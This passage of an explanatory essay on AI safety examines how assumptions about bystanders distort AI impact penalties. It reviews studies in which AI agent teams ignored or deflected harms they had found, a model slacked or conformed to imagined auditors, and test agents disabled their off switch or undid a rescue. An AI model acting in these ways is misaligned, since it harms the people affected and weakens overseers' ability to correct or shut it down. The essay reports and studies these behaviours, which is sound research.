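On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview's teams tested the finished program less often than the single agent did and discovered harm less often, even though each team had nine agents who might have noticed it. When teams did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. More generally, agents in teams were more likely to deflect, rationalize or ignore a problem. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent discovered the harm in 27% of team runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the news task. No Mythos Preview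 team discovered it on the news task.

### How much the behaviour explains, and what helped

Srinivasan and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference in outcomes goes along with differences in behaviour. Across 1,054 sepsis runs, safety scores were 24.1 points higher for working alone than for working in a team. This advantage fell to 18.4 points after controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, to 16.8 after adding whether anyone had discovered harm, and to 3.9 after adding whether anyone had tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

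They made the same calculation for several changes to the team:

| Arrangement (sepsis task) | Points gained over the ordinary team | Share the three behaviours account for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

Although testing and fixing account for 84% of the gap, they may not have caused the improvement, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours account for just 16% of the gap, a figure that is not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation only for the other task.

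The last remedy in the table was the most reliable. It made one of the coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could edit anyone's files, and it had the manager write the safety document before dividing up the work. This combination brought the sepsis teams back into the range of single agents. On the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points short. An independent ethics lead also worked for Opus 4.1's consulting proposals. The document alone hardly changed whether agents tested anything, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious about their own part.

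Reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Requiring coders to report concerns to the manager did not help either, nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Making one agent responsible, by contrast, mostly worked. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that Naumov and Tao's theorem does not predict this pattern, although it seems to fit. The theorem concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented, whereas their experiments measured whether agents in a team let through harms that they would have stopped alone.

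Appointing a lead needn't change what the other coders think of their colleagues. If they believed that somebody else was looking after safety, they can keep believing it, and they are now right. In the leaking valve example, this is like raising the real $q$ without changing the assumption.

It is unclear whether the coders expected anyone else to fix the fault. The study measured what agents did, and no agent calculated what would have happened without it. Deflecting is the recorded behaviour closest to relying on somebody else, but an agent that deflects names who *should* fix the fault without predicting that they will. A coder that never runs the finished program may trust its colleagues, or may just be doing the part it was given. The same doubt arises about humans, since *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) cites reports from bystanders who had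 not expected anyone else to step in.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to varying how dependable the others are. Six agents contributed to a pool that had to reach a shared target, and most models contributed less as the number of generous Grok 4.20 players rose from one to five. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell below their fair share, but they stopped contributing once the pool had reached the target, when there was nothing left to prevent. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less from the start and while the pool was still short, which is closer to relying on the others to contribute. Qwen3-235B showed no such decline. These results are associations rather than causal effects, because the players could react to one another.

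### Auditors who exist only in the prompt

Shehata and Li (2026) use the psychologists' term in another experiment, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They gave models a puzzle that required linking three facts in a long log to find the right identifier. Every prompt also included a wrong identifier as a preliminary guess. Some prompts told the model that one or more named AI auditors, none of which existed, would check its answer and correct any errors. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt added that they had all already agreed on the wrong identifier.

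The study comprised 22,500 trials, with background text from three benchmarks (standard test sets). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and background text | No auditor | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
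| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

The single-auditor column tests the competent assumption, because the auditor will correct mistakes but has expressed no view. A model that leaves the work to others should put in less effort here. In eight of the nine rows, accuracy changed by at most 4 points. The exception is GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25% but the model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of trials, which looks like slacking.

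The general collapse in accuracy comes with two auditors, when the prompt first claims that they agree on a wrong answer. Shehata and Li conclude that the expected consensus causes the collapse, not the mere presence of others. This is closer to conformity, where a person repeats the majority's mistake because they believe it, than to a bystander effect, where a person relies on others to act. If responsibility were spreading thinner, one would also expect accuracy to keep falling as the panel grew. Accuracy was usually lowest with two auditors and partly recovered with more, although the mix of auditors changed too.

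Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect in any condition, including on Multi-Challenge, where its score could have fallen substantially. But the model lost 14 points on the news task when it worked in a team, so resisting an imaginary majority is evidently a different skill from looking after a shared program. This study also measures behaviour. Shehata and Li scored answers and reasoning, and did not ask the models to estimate what would happen if they did nothing.

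### When leaving it to others is right

An AI is often right to stand by. When the technician who catches eight leaks in ten is on duty, closing the valve isn't worth the stoppage, so an AI with $q$ fixed at 1 makes the right choice even though it miscalculates its effect.

Helpers can also do harm. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that a coder who keeps to its assigned part may just be following instructions sensibly, and that taking the initiative outside that part can itself produce unsafe outcomes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue more generally that when several well-meaning agents can each start something that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement, somebody will start it more often than is best. Suppose nine AIs can each shut down a factory that ought to stay open, and each has an independent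 10% chance of thinking it should close. The chance that at least one shuts it down is $1 - 0.9^9$, or about 61%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity to discourage acting alone.

The volunteer's dilemma describes the opposite risk, that too few of the same nine AIs will act. Which risk is greater depends on what a single agent can do. One AI is enough to close a leaking valve or to shut a factory that should have stayed open. A safety lead helps with both risks if the others leave the decision to the lead.

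But an AI can defer to people without believing that they never fail. It can leave the valve to the technician because valves are the technician's job, set $q$ at 0.6, and call them. If the call adds almost nothing to the loss and raises $q$ to 0.9, the expected loss is 10, compared with 30 for closing the valve and 40 for standing by without calling. An AI with $q$ fixed at 1 has no reason to call, because it assumes the technician is already on the way. Srinivasan and colleagues' rule that coders report concerns to the manager did not close the gap, perhaps because a coder that never tests the program has nothing to report.

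## When each assumption overstates or understates the AI's effect

When an AI closes a leaking valve, assuming that people are passive overstates its effect, and assuming that they are competent understates it. If the AI instead gets in the way of a technician closing the valve, the passive assumption misses the effect entirely and the competent assumption overstates it. A designer therefore can't correct for the passive assumption simply by marking its figures down.

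### Four cases from one valve

Suppose again that the leak does damage of 100 unless somebody closes the valve in time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only one harm is possible, that everybody knows how large it would be, and that whatever the AI tries to do works. For now, the calculation leaves out the 30 lost by halting production.

If the AI closes a valve that was already leaking, it prevents expected damage of $100(1-q)$. If the AI knocks the valve and starts the leak, the technician may still repair it in time, so the expected harm is also $100(1-q)$.

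Now suppose the valve is already leaking and the AI parks a trolley across the only door. The technician can't get in, so the damage is 100 for certain instead of $100(1-q)$. The harm is

$$100 - 100(1-q) = 100q,$$

which is larger the better the technician is.

The AI might break a valve beyond repair when somebody else would otherwise have broken it with probability $p$. The expected damage without the AI was already $100p$, so the AI adds only $100(1-p)$.

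| What the AI does | True effect | Claimed effect, passive assumption | Claimed effect, competent assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a leak it did not cause | Benefit of $100(1-q)$ | Benefit of 100 | 0 |
| Causes a leak that people may repair | Harm of $100(1-q)$ | Harm of 100 | 0 |
| Blocks the technician during a leak | Harm of $100q$ | 0 | Harm of 100 |
| Does damage that someone else might have done | Harm of $100(1-p)$ | Harm of 100 | 0 |

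The table is derived from these premises, not from an experiment. Its bottom row also stretches the terms, using "passive" to mean that nobody else would have touched the valve and "competent" to mean that somebody else was able and willing to wreck it. A designer who trusts the factory's engineers would set $q$ near 1 but $p$ near 0, so $p$ needs its own estimate.

The direction of the error depends on whether the technician is free to work in the baseline or in the world with the AI's action. If the technician catches eight leaks in ten, the passive assumption overstates the expected damage by 80 in the world where the technician is free. When the AI closes the valve or blocks the door, that world is the baseline, so the AI looks 80 better than it is. When the AI causes the leak, that world is the one with the AI's action, so the AI looks 80 worse. The competent assumption understates the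 expected damage in the same world by 20, so it makes the AI look 20 worse when it closes the valve or blocks the door and 20 better when it causes the leak.

No fixed discount can correct the passive figures. Dividing them all by five would give the right answer, 20, both for a leak the AI stops and for one it causes, but it would still give 0 for the blocked door, where the true harm is 80.

If the AI's actions always work, an assumption about bystanders can shrink the estimated effect to zero but can't make a harm look like a benefit. It can do so if the AI sometimes fails. Suppose the AI closes only seven leaking valves in ten, and the technician stays away when the AI is on the job. The true effect is then $70 - 80 = -10$, so the factory would be better off without the AI, but the passive assumption gives a benefit of 70.

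Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a dispute with this structure. A self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Bob says that he would have swerved and escaped unhurt if the car had warned him. Beckers and colleagues score the outcomes as 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision. If Bob has a probability $q$ of pulling off his manoeuvre and would otherwise have crashed, then compared with alerting him, the fence is worth

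$$0.5 - q.$$

This calculation uses the paper's scores, but the formula is not from the paper. Hitting the fence leaves a driver who can't react 0.5 better off, and a driver as good as Bob says he is 0.5 worse off. The paper's definition of harm shows that the two sides disagree about whether alerting Bob belongs among the car's options, but it doesn't settle which side is right.

### Blocking a rescuer

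Blocking the technician is probably the easiest of these harms to overlook, because the AI never touches the valve. American law does recognise this kind of harm. In *Riggs v. Colis*, a case about a man who had drawn a knife, the court quotes a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under this rule, anyone who intentionally stops a third person from giving necessary aid is liable for the physical harm caused "by the absence of the aid". Colis maintained that he drew the knife in self-defence, not to prevent a rescue. A neighbouring rule covers people who prevent a rescue through negligence, which is closer to a robot that leaves its trolley in a doorway.

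*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) measures something similar in a simulated factory, though nobody there is in danger. Two agents each have to make a box, and there is only one key. The learning agent can leave with the key or put it back on the way out.

| What the learning agent does | Its own reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | −24 | −123 |
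| Returns it on the way out | −25 | −33 |
| Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Keeping the key raises the learning agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 90. The learning agent's reward includes the other's reward multiplied by a "caring coefficient", so it returns the key as soon as that coefficient exceeds $1/90$, or about 0.011. This small coefficient is enough provided that the learning agent expects the other agent to come for the key. If it expected the other agent to stand still, returning the key would not change the other's reward, so it would keep the key however large the coefficient was. The experiments did not include this case, but the result follows from the reward formula.

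The same goes for an impact penalty. If the passive assumption sets the effect of blocking the door at 0, the penalty is 0 for any $\lambda$, so a designer can't make up for the assumption by raising $\lambda$.

A starting-state baseline can even give the AI a reason to obstruct people, as it did with the sushi. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent with this baseline went out of its way to stop a pallet from reaching a person. An AI that starts up in the middle of a leak might likewise keep the technician out, because repairing the valve would change the starting state.

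### Damage that someone else would have done

According to the table, an AI that smashes a valve with its own gripper does no harm if somebody else was certain to smash it a moment later. This is correct about expected damage but seems wrong as a verdict on the AI. Philosophers call such cases preemption and have long argued about them. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that it has mistaken for a rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill everyone there anyway, so the drone made no difference to how many refugees died, yet intuitively it harmed them.

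*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses a milder version. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have done it a moment later. Comparing the robbery with a world in which Alice leaves Bob alone gives a harm of 0, because Eve takes the clubs in that world. The paper instead holds Eve's actual conduct fixed. She didn't rob Bob, since Alice got there first, so in the comparison world nobody robs him and the harm is 1. For the valve, this amounts to setting $p$ to 0. The passive assumption misstates the expected difference here but gives the verdict most people want.

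Unfortunately, the same remedy fails for the blocked technician. In the actual world the technician did not close the valve, because the AI was in the way. Hold that fixed, and the factory floods whether or not the AI blocks the door, so the harm comes out as 0. All the harm in this case passes through the technician's conduct, and a comparison that excludes the AI's influence on people excludes all of it. (This is an application of their definition, not an example they give.)

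Richens and colleagues use different comparisons for different questions. They describe two situations with the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Alice's act counts as harmful in both situations if Eve's conduct is held fixed, and as harmless in both if it can vary. They hold it fixed for the theft but let it vary for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob in order to change what Eve would do. Even an AI that could predict Eve's conduct perfectly would need someone to tell it which comparison to make.

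Beckers and colleagues avoid choosing. They count an act as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default level, and they accept any of several comparisons as proof of causation, including ones that hold other facts fixed. Under this definition, smashing the doomed valve and blocking a technician who would have closed it are both harmful. Richens and colleagues object that the definition counts too many acts as harmful, because an act can help cause a bad outcome without being what we would call a harm. An AI whose penalty used such a definition would sometimes be penalized for harmless acts, which would make it more reluctant to act at all.

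### Credit for rescues and penalties for every change

Even with the right figure for an effect, an AI's behaviour depends on how its reward uses that figure. Let $d$ be the value lost relative to the baseline, so that $d$ is negative when the AI has made things better. There are three simple ways to build a penalty from it:

$$d, \qquad \max(d, 0), \qquad |d|.$$

A signed penalty uses $d$ itself, so the AI gets credit for averting harm. Using $\max(d,0)$ penalizes the AI for losses but gives it no credit for improvements. An unsigned penalty uses $|d|$, which penalizes the AI for any change, good or bad.

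The choice matters most for rescues, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the technician catches eight leaks in ten, $\lambda$ is 1, and the penalty treats the averted damage and the 30 in lost production as separate changes and adds them up. Closing the valve then changes the AI's reward by these amounts:

| Penalty | Passive assumption ($q=0$) | Accurate forecast ($q=0.8$) | Competent assumption ($q=1$) |
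|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | +70 | −10 | −30 |
| Losses only | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Unsigned | −130 | −50 | −30 |

With a signed penalty, the passive assumption leads to the same needless stoppages as before. With an unsigned penalty, it makes closing the valve appear to have an enormous impact. If the task gave a reward of 100 for each closed valve, the AI would close them under the competent assumption, where its help seems unnecessary, but not under the passive one, where it assumes nobody else will act.

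Accurate forecasts don't fix this. If the technician catches only one leak in ten, closing the valve leaves the factory 60 better off on average, yet the unsigned penalty is 120, and it grows with the benefit of the rescue.

Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty has to distinguish positive, neutral and negative side effects, and they give an example that involves no bystanders. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases, relative to a plant that isn't running. It will prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, doesn't help, because a high value makes the AI shut the plant down and a low one risks the release of toxic waste. If the AI also found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage the AI from using it.

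Some researchers trace the idea of penalizing all impact to an assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. That is plausible for a tidy living room but less so for a baseline in which nobody ever closes a valve, so the passive assumption is a particularly bad match for a penalty that treats good and bad effects alike. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that we really want "a low negative impact", but they penalize impact in general because they see no way to define the negative kind in advance. The valve example avoids this problem only because we stipulate that a flood is bad.

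Combining the passive assumption with an unsigned penalty can also lead an AI to undo a rescue. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, every agent with an inaction baseline and an unsigned penalty put the rescued vase back on the belt. Similarly, if an AI treats people as passive, its inaction baseline is a flooded factory. Once it has collected its reward for closing the valve, it can reduce its penalty by opening the valve again. Under the competent assumption, the baseline is a dry factory, so reopening the valve would not reduce the penalty.

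The main reason to use an unsigned penalty is to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can keep more of its options open by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't count that gain. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that used relative reachability or a similar measure with an inaction baseline. These agents disabled the switch when penalized only for losses, but not when penalized for every difference. The pattern didn't hold in another test, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Turner and colleagues' agent passed all five of their tests with an unsigned penalty. When they changed the penalty to count only losses, the agent failed the off-switch test and passed the other four.

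This advantage depends on the baseline including someone who would use the switch. In both sets of experiments, the simulator shuts the agent down unless the agent intervenes. If the agent's model assumed that nobody would ever switch it off, its forecasts would be practically the same with a working switch as with a disabled one, and even an unsigned penalty would be close to zero. Disabling the switch stops a rescuer when someone is on the way to switch off an AI that is doing damage.

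An AI that gets credit for improvements can help too much because of the weight it puts on others, even if it forecasts their behavior correctly. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised the caring coefficient, which sets that weight, their agent began to carry extra wood to the factory for the next agent, which could have fetched it with the same effort or less. They also tried a reward that counts only losses to others, in a world where several agents want to play with the same doll. An agent that got credit for improvements moved the doll closer to most of the others, while one that counted only losses left it in place because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

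Richens and colleagues propose a compromise that counts both harm and benefit but gives harm more weight. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but with the second treatment, 10% of patients die who would have lived without it. We can't learn this from survival rates alone, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

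The valve case has the same structure if the stoppage is counted. Closing the valve wastes 30 if the technician would have come and saves 70 if not. For a technician who catches six leaks in ten, the expected benefit is $0.4 \times 70 = 28$ and the expected harm is $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. An AI that weighs them equally closes the valve, while one that counts harm double compares 28 with 36 and leaves the valve to the technician. But an AI that sets $q$ to 0 calculates an expected benefit of 70 and no expected harm, so it closes the valve however much weight its designer puts on harm.

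## Forecasting what people will do, or holding them to a norm

A designer who wants to avoid both extremes can count how many leaking valves the technician closes over a year. If the technician closes 60 out of 100, the AI can use $q = 0.6$, and its claimed effects then match the true ones.

The designer needn't be certain of $q$. The expected loss, $100(1-q)$, is linear in $q$, so a designer who thinks 0.5 and 0.7 equally likely gets the same expected loss, 40, as one who is certain of 0.6. An error of 0.1 in $q$ changes the claimed effect by 10, but it changes what the AI does only if the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of 0.7.

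### When a good average misleads

Suppose the technician catches nine leaks in ten by day but only three in ten at night, and 80 of the 100 leaks on record happened by day. The technician caught 78 of the 100, so the AI sets $q$ at 0.78 and leaves every leak to the technician. This is the right choice by day, but at night waiting loses 70 on average, while closing the valve would lose 30. The designer can make a separate forecast for each shift, but the night forecast would then rest on only 20 leaks.

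Conditions can also change after the AI has learned from them. Richens and colleagues prove that standard learning algorithms, which can't reason about what would have happened otherwise, will pursue harmful policies after some of these changes.

A different problem arises when several people could help, because they may all fail for the same reason. Say three technicians each miss one leak in ten. If they miss leaks independently, all three miss the same one only once in a thousand. But if half of each technician's misses happen because a shared alarm failed, all three miss about one leak in twenty together. That is fifty times as many, even though the estimate for each technician was correct. If a leak could do damage of 10,000, the expected loss from waiting is about 500 rather than 10, so the AI should accept the 30 in lost production instead of waiting.

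Rare failures are hard to measure even without a shared alarm. If a leak could do damage of 100,000, closing the valve is worthwhile if the chance that nobody comes exceeds 3 in 10,000. A record of 1,000 leaks without a miss isn't enough to tell whether it does, because that record is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a miss rate of 3 in 1,000. This is one reason to keep a range for $q$.

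People often ignore such small chances. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern imagine a carmaker choosing between a car that drives at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, and a slower car with half that risk. They give a quick safe trip a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9 and a death −1,000,000. The slower car has an expected utility of about 0.4 and the faster one about 0, but buyers in the example prefer the faster car. To match that preference, *Quantifying Harm* applies a weighting function that can treat a tiny probability as zero. It also notes that people sometimes give small chances too much weight, as when many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and more people died as a result.

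Weighting may describe buyers well, but it is a dangerous way to build a baseline. If an AI treats a small chance that nobody will come down as zero, it is again assuming that bystanders are competent, and it does so where a mistake would cause the greatest loss.

### A vase that one person in ten knocks over

Even a perfect forecast can be the wrong thing to compare with, as with the sushi that somebody has a 10% chance of eating. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI whose baseline is to stay still in a room. A person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The AI should not interfere with the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

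Give an intact vase a value of 1 and a broken one 0. The average baseline is then 0.9, a state that never occurs. If the penalty is the distance from the baseline in either direction, the two comparisons give these results:

| What this person was going to do | What the AI does | Penalty against the average | Penalty against this person's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock the vase over | Leaves them alone | 0.9 | 0 |
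| Knock the vase over | Stops them | 0.1 | 1 |
| Leave the vase intact | Leaves them alone | 0.1 | 0 |
| Leave the vase intact | Breaks the vase | 0.9 | 1 |

Against the average, the AI lowers its penalty by 0.8 if it stops the person. It also pays only 0.8 extra for breaking a vase that would have survived, when it should pay 1, so it has too little reason to be careful. With a clumsier person the second fault gets worse. If 60% of visitors knock the vase over, the average is 0.4, and an AI facing one of the careful visitors can reduce its penalty from 0.6 to 0.4 by smashing the vase. (The 10% is from the appendix. The penalties are arithmetic.)

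The same fault appears in the remedy that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, which rewards only the future tasks that a second agent following the baseline could also complete. Their formula draws chance events separately for the AI's world and the baseline world. Suppose one future task needs the vase, and the time it takes doesn't matter. If the AI does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the AI guards the vase, the probability rises to $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. An AI with no job therefore gains 0.09 by interfering.

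If the same chance events happen in both worlds, so that a person who is clumsy in one is clumsy in the other, doing nothing and guarding the vase both give 0.9, and the incentive disappears. Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining interference this way, so that doing nothing should be the best policy for every fixed sequence of chance events, not merely on average. In a simulator, a programmer can arrange this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines every later "random" event. People have no seed to fix, so the appendix leaves open how to do this outside simulation.

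More data would not remove the difficulty. A long record of visitors gives the 10% figure, but once the AI has stopped this visitor, nobody can observe what they would have done. Averages only narrow the range of possible answers. In the medical example from Richens and colleagues, the survival rates alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients being killed by a treatment when they would otherwise have lived.

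An AI can sometimes bring its forecast closer to the comparison that Krakovna and colleagues want by better observing the particular person. Whatever the yearly average, $q$ is near 1 for a technician who is already in the corridor with a wrench and near 0 for one who is asleep.

### The case for comparing probabilities

Lindner and colleagues argue for the opposite approach, developing a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein. In a chaotic world, tiny disturbances change almost everything that follows, so an AI that compares its own future with one specific alternative is heavily penalized for taking a step. They would instead compare the probability of each state given the AI's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over every disturbance the AI did not cause. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

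The benchmark *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) already measured side effects in a similar way, though only for testing. Its small worlds contain patterns of cells that grow and die, and some have devices that create new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley sampled 1,000 states from a run without the agent's actions and 1,000 from after the agent had finished, then compared how densely each type of cell filled each place. Two equally dense random patterns therefore count as similar even if they differ in every detail. The method is somewhat noisy, since two samples from runs with no agent still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells.

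Averaging suits people less well than it suits cells that nobody cares about individually. Suppose an AI locks the clumsy visitor out, rolls a ten-sided die, and smashes the vase if it lands on one. The vase survives with probability 0.9, as in the baseline, so a penalty based only on the vase's probabilities is zero.

In the leaking valve example, the AI needs to know what the technician was going to do only if its penalty treats gains and losses differently, for instance by counting every change or giving harm extra weight. If the AI just subtracts losses from gains, $q$ is enough, because Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference between the two average outcomes. For the technician who catches six leaks in ten, the benefit of 28 and the harm of 18 differ by 10, which is the same result that $q$ alone gives.

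### Counting on people to do their duty

The technician's employer both predicts that they will close leaking valves and requires it as part of their job. A designer could define the baseline by that requirement.

Richens and colleagues show how a duty changes what counts as harm. If Alice has a set of golf clubs that would make Bob happy and she keeps them, she fails to benefit him but doesn't harm him. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them harms him. Bob ends up without clubs in both cases, but they compare Alice's conduct with a different default action in each, because a friend may keep her clubs while a clerk has to hand them over. Likewise, a passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated fails to benefit the patient, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does harm by withholding it.

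Beckers and colleagues attach the standard to the outcome instead. Their default utility $d$ is how well off somebody can reasonably expect to be, and an act does harm only if it causes an outcome below that level. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him. In much of Europe the same customer does no harm. *Quantifying Harm* gives the size of the harm as

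$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\ u_{\text{alternative}}) - u_{\text{actual}}\bigr),$$

where $u$ is the utility of an outcome. Suppose the customary tip is \$20, which counts as 0.2, but the customer has only \$5. Leaving all \$5 does no harm, since nothing better was possible. Leaving \$1 does a harm of $0.05 - 0.01 = 0.04$.

The choice of default can reverse a decision. In another of their examples, a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient completely or, with a small probability, kills them. If that probability is 10% and the patient expects full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has got used to the medicine and expects 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so the medicine is less harmful even though the probabilities are the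 same.

The simplest norm for bystanders is that they do the repairs that are their job and don't break things. In the valve example, this means setting $q$ to 1 and $p$, the chance that somebody else would have broken the valve, to 0. The next table compares this norm with an accurate forecast for a technician who catches six leaks in ten and a valve that somebody else would have broken nine times in ten.

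| What the AI does | Forecast | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a leak it did not cause | Benefit of 40 | 0 |
| Causes a leak that the technician may repair | Harm of 40 | 0 |
| Blocks the technician during a leak | Harm of 60 | Harm of 100 |
| Smashes a valve that was probably doomed | Harm of 10 | Harm of 100 |

The norm does well in the bottom two rows. With a forecast, an AI can discount the harm of blocking the technician because the technician is lazy, and the harm of smashing the valve because other people are vandals. The norm prevents both. Holding other people's actual conduct fixed, by contrast, missed the harm of blocking the technician.

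It does badly in the top two rows. An AI that assumes everyone does their duty assigns no value to closing a valve that the technician will miss, and it can cause leaks without penalty because repairing them is someone else's job. The default utility of Beckers and colleagues avoids the second mistake. If the factory can expect a dry floor, an AI that starts a leak does a harm of 100 whenever a flood follows, which happens 40% of the time with this technician. The designer therefore still needs the forecast to calculate the expected harm.

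Under a default utility, people who had no duty to help can also count as causing harm. Richens and colleagues extend the golf story to show this. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club, and Alice, who owes him nothing, keeps her clubs. For Eve's robbery to count as a harm, the default must be that Bob isn't robbed. But then Alice has harmed him too, because he would have been safe with her clubs. In the factory, if a saboteur counts as causing harm under such a default, so would every visitor who walked past the leak and could have closed the valve.

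### What happens by default and what should happen

Most work on impact penalties deliberately avoids norms. In the comments on her 2020 post, Krakovna (username Vika) explained that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the AI did not cause, so that the AI has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input for each new environment, and researchers want impact measures that work without it.

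The commenter who had raised the question was not quite satisfied. He replied that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna thought the word "killing" produced part of this feeling because it already implies responsibility. If nobody had deployed the AI and a person had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the AI's impact. Turner asked, "how do you know what should happen?" He also suggested a compromise: train a simpler policy that behaves normally and use it in place of the null action.

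Her answer is persuasive for a robot that nobody had to switch on, but less so once people have come to rely on the AI. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives an example involving human drivers. If each driver's impact is measured against doing nothing from this moment on, the baseline is a driver who has fallen comatose at the wheel. That would cause crashes and enormous traffic jams, so every driver who stays awake counts as having a huge impact on you. Shah thinks people compare a driver with what they expected the driver to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while falling comatose has a great deal.

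One could reply that the inaction baseline should start earlier, with the driver never leaving the garage. Shah objects that the roads in that baseline would always be empty, so you would always feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph. Expectations are also hard to use as a baseline, because they are subjective and hard to elicit, and one person may hold conflicting ones. Shah agrees that his baseline would be hard to turn into code. He offers it as an account of what people call impact and doesn't claim that it would make a good penalty.

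"Expected" is also ambiguous, since it can mean predicted or required. When we expect drivers to stay awake, we mean both that they will and that they must. The unreliable technician's manager requires ten repairs out of ten but predicts six, so a designer who asks people what they expected to happen could get either number.

### The comparison people make themselves

Psychologists have tested which comparisons people use when they assign responsibility. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) reports a study in which 50 people saw 16 simulated commutes that all ended late. In each commute, a human and an AI shared the car. The human knew about road closures, the AI had data on which streets were congested, and at some point the human had to decide who would drive the rest of the way.

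The commutes came in pairs with the same route and the same decision, but the other decision would have got the car there on time in only one of each pair. Participants held the human about 6.5 points more responsible in that version, on a 100-point scale. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 13.8, so there may be no real difference. A model that combined whether the other decision would have got the car there on time with how strongly one would have expected the human to decide differently matched participants' average judgements of the human well, with a correlation of 0.83.

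For the AI, the researchers tried a model based partly on whether the car would have arrived on time without the AI's help, which is close to an inaction baseline. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with people's judgements, compared with 0.96 for a model that only counted how long the AI had driven. This counts against the idea that an inaction baseline captures how people see an AI's effect, though judgements of the AI varied little between commutes. Participants also disagreed about the human. Time at the wheel best predicted the judgements of 21 of the 50, more than any other model did.

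Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (2026), studied a simpler relationship. A red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue figure can move boxes into or out of its way. Separate groups of 50 people judged what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue (the counterfactual judgement), and how responsible blue was for the result. The first two judgements together predicted the third with a correlation of 0.93. Intention alone gave 0.90, and the counterfactual judgement alone gave 0.68. In a second experiment, where blue could also mislead red about its intentions, the counterfactual judgement alone did slightly better than intention alone (0.86 against 0.83), and both together reached 0.92.

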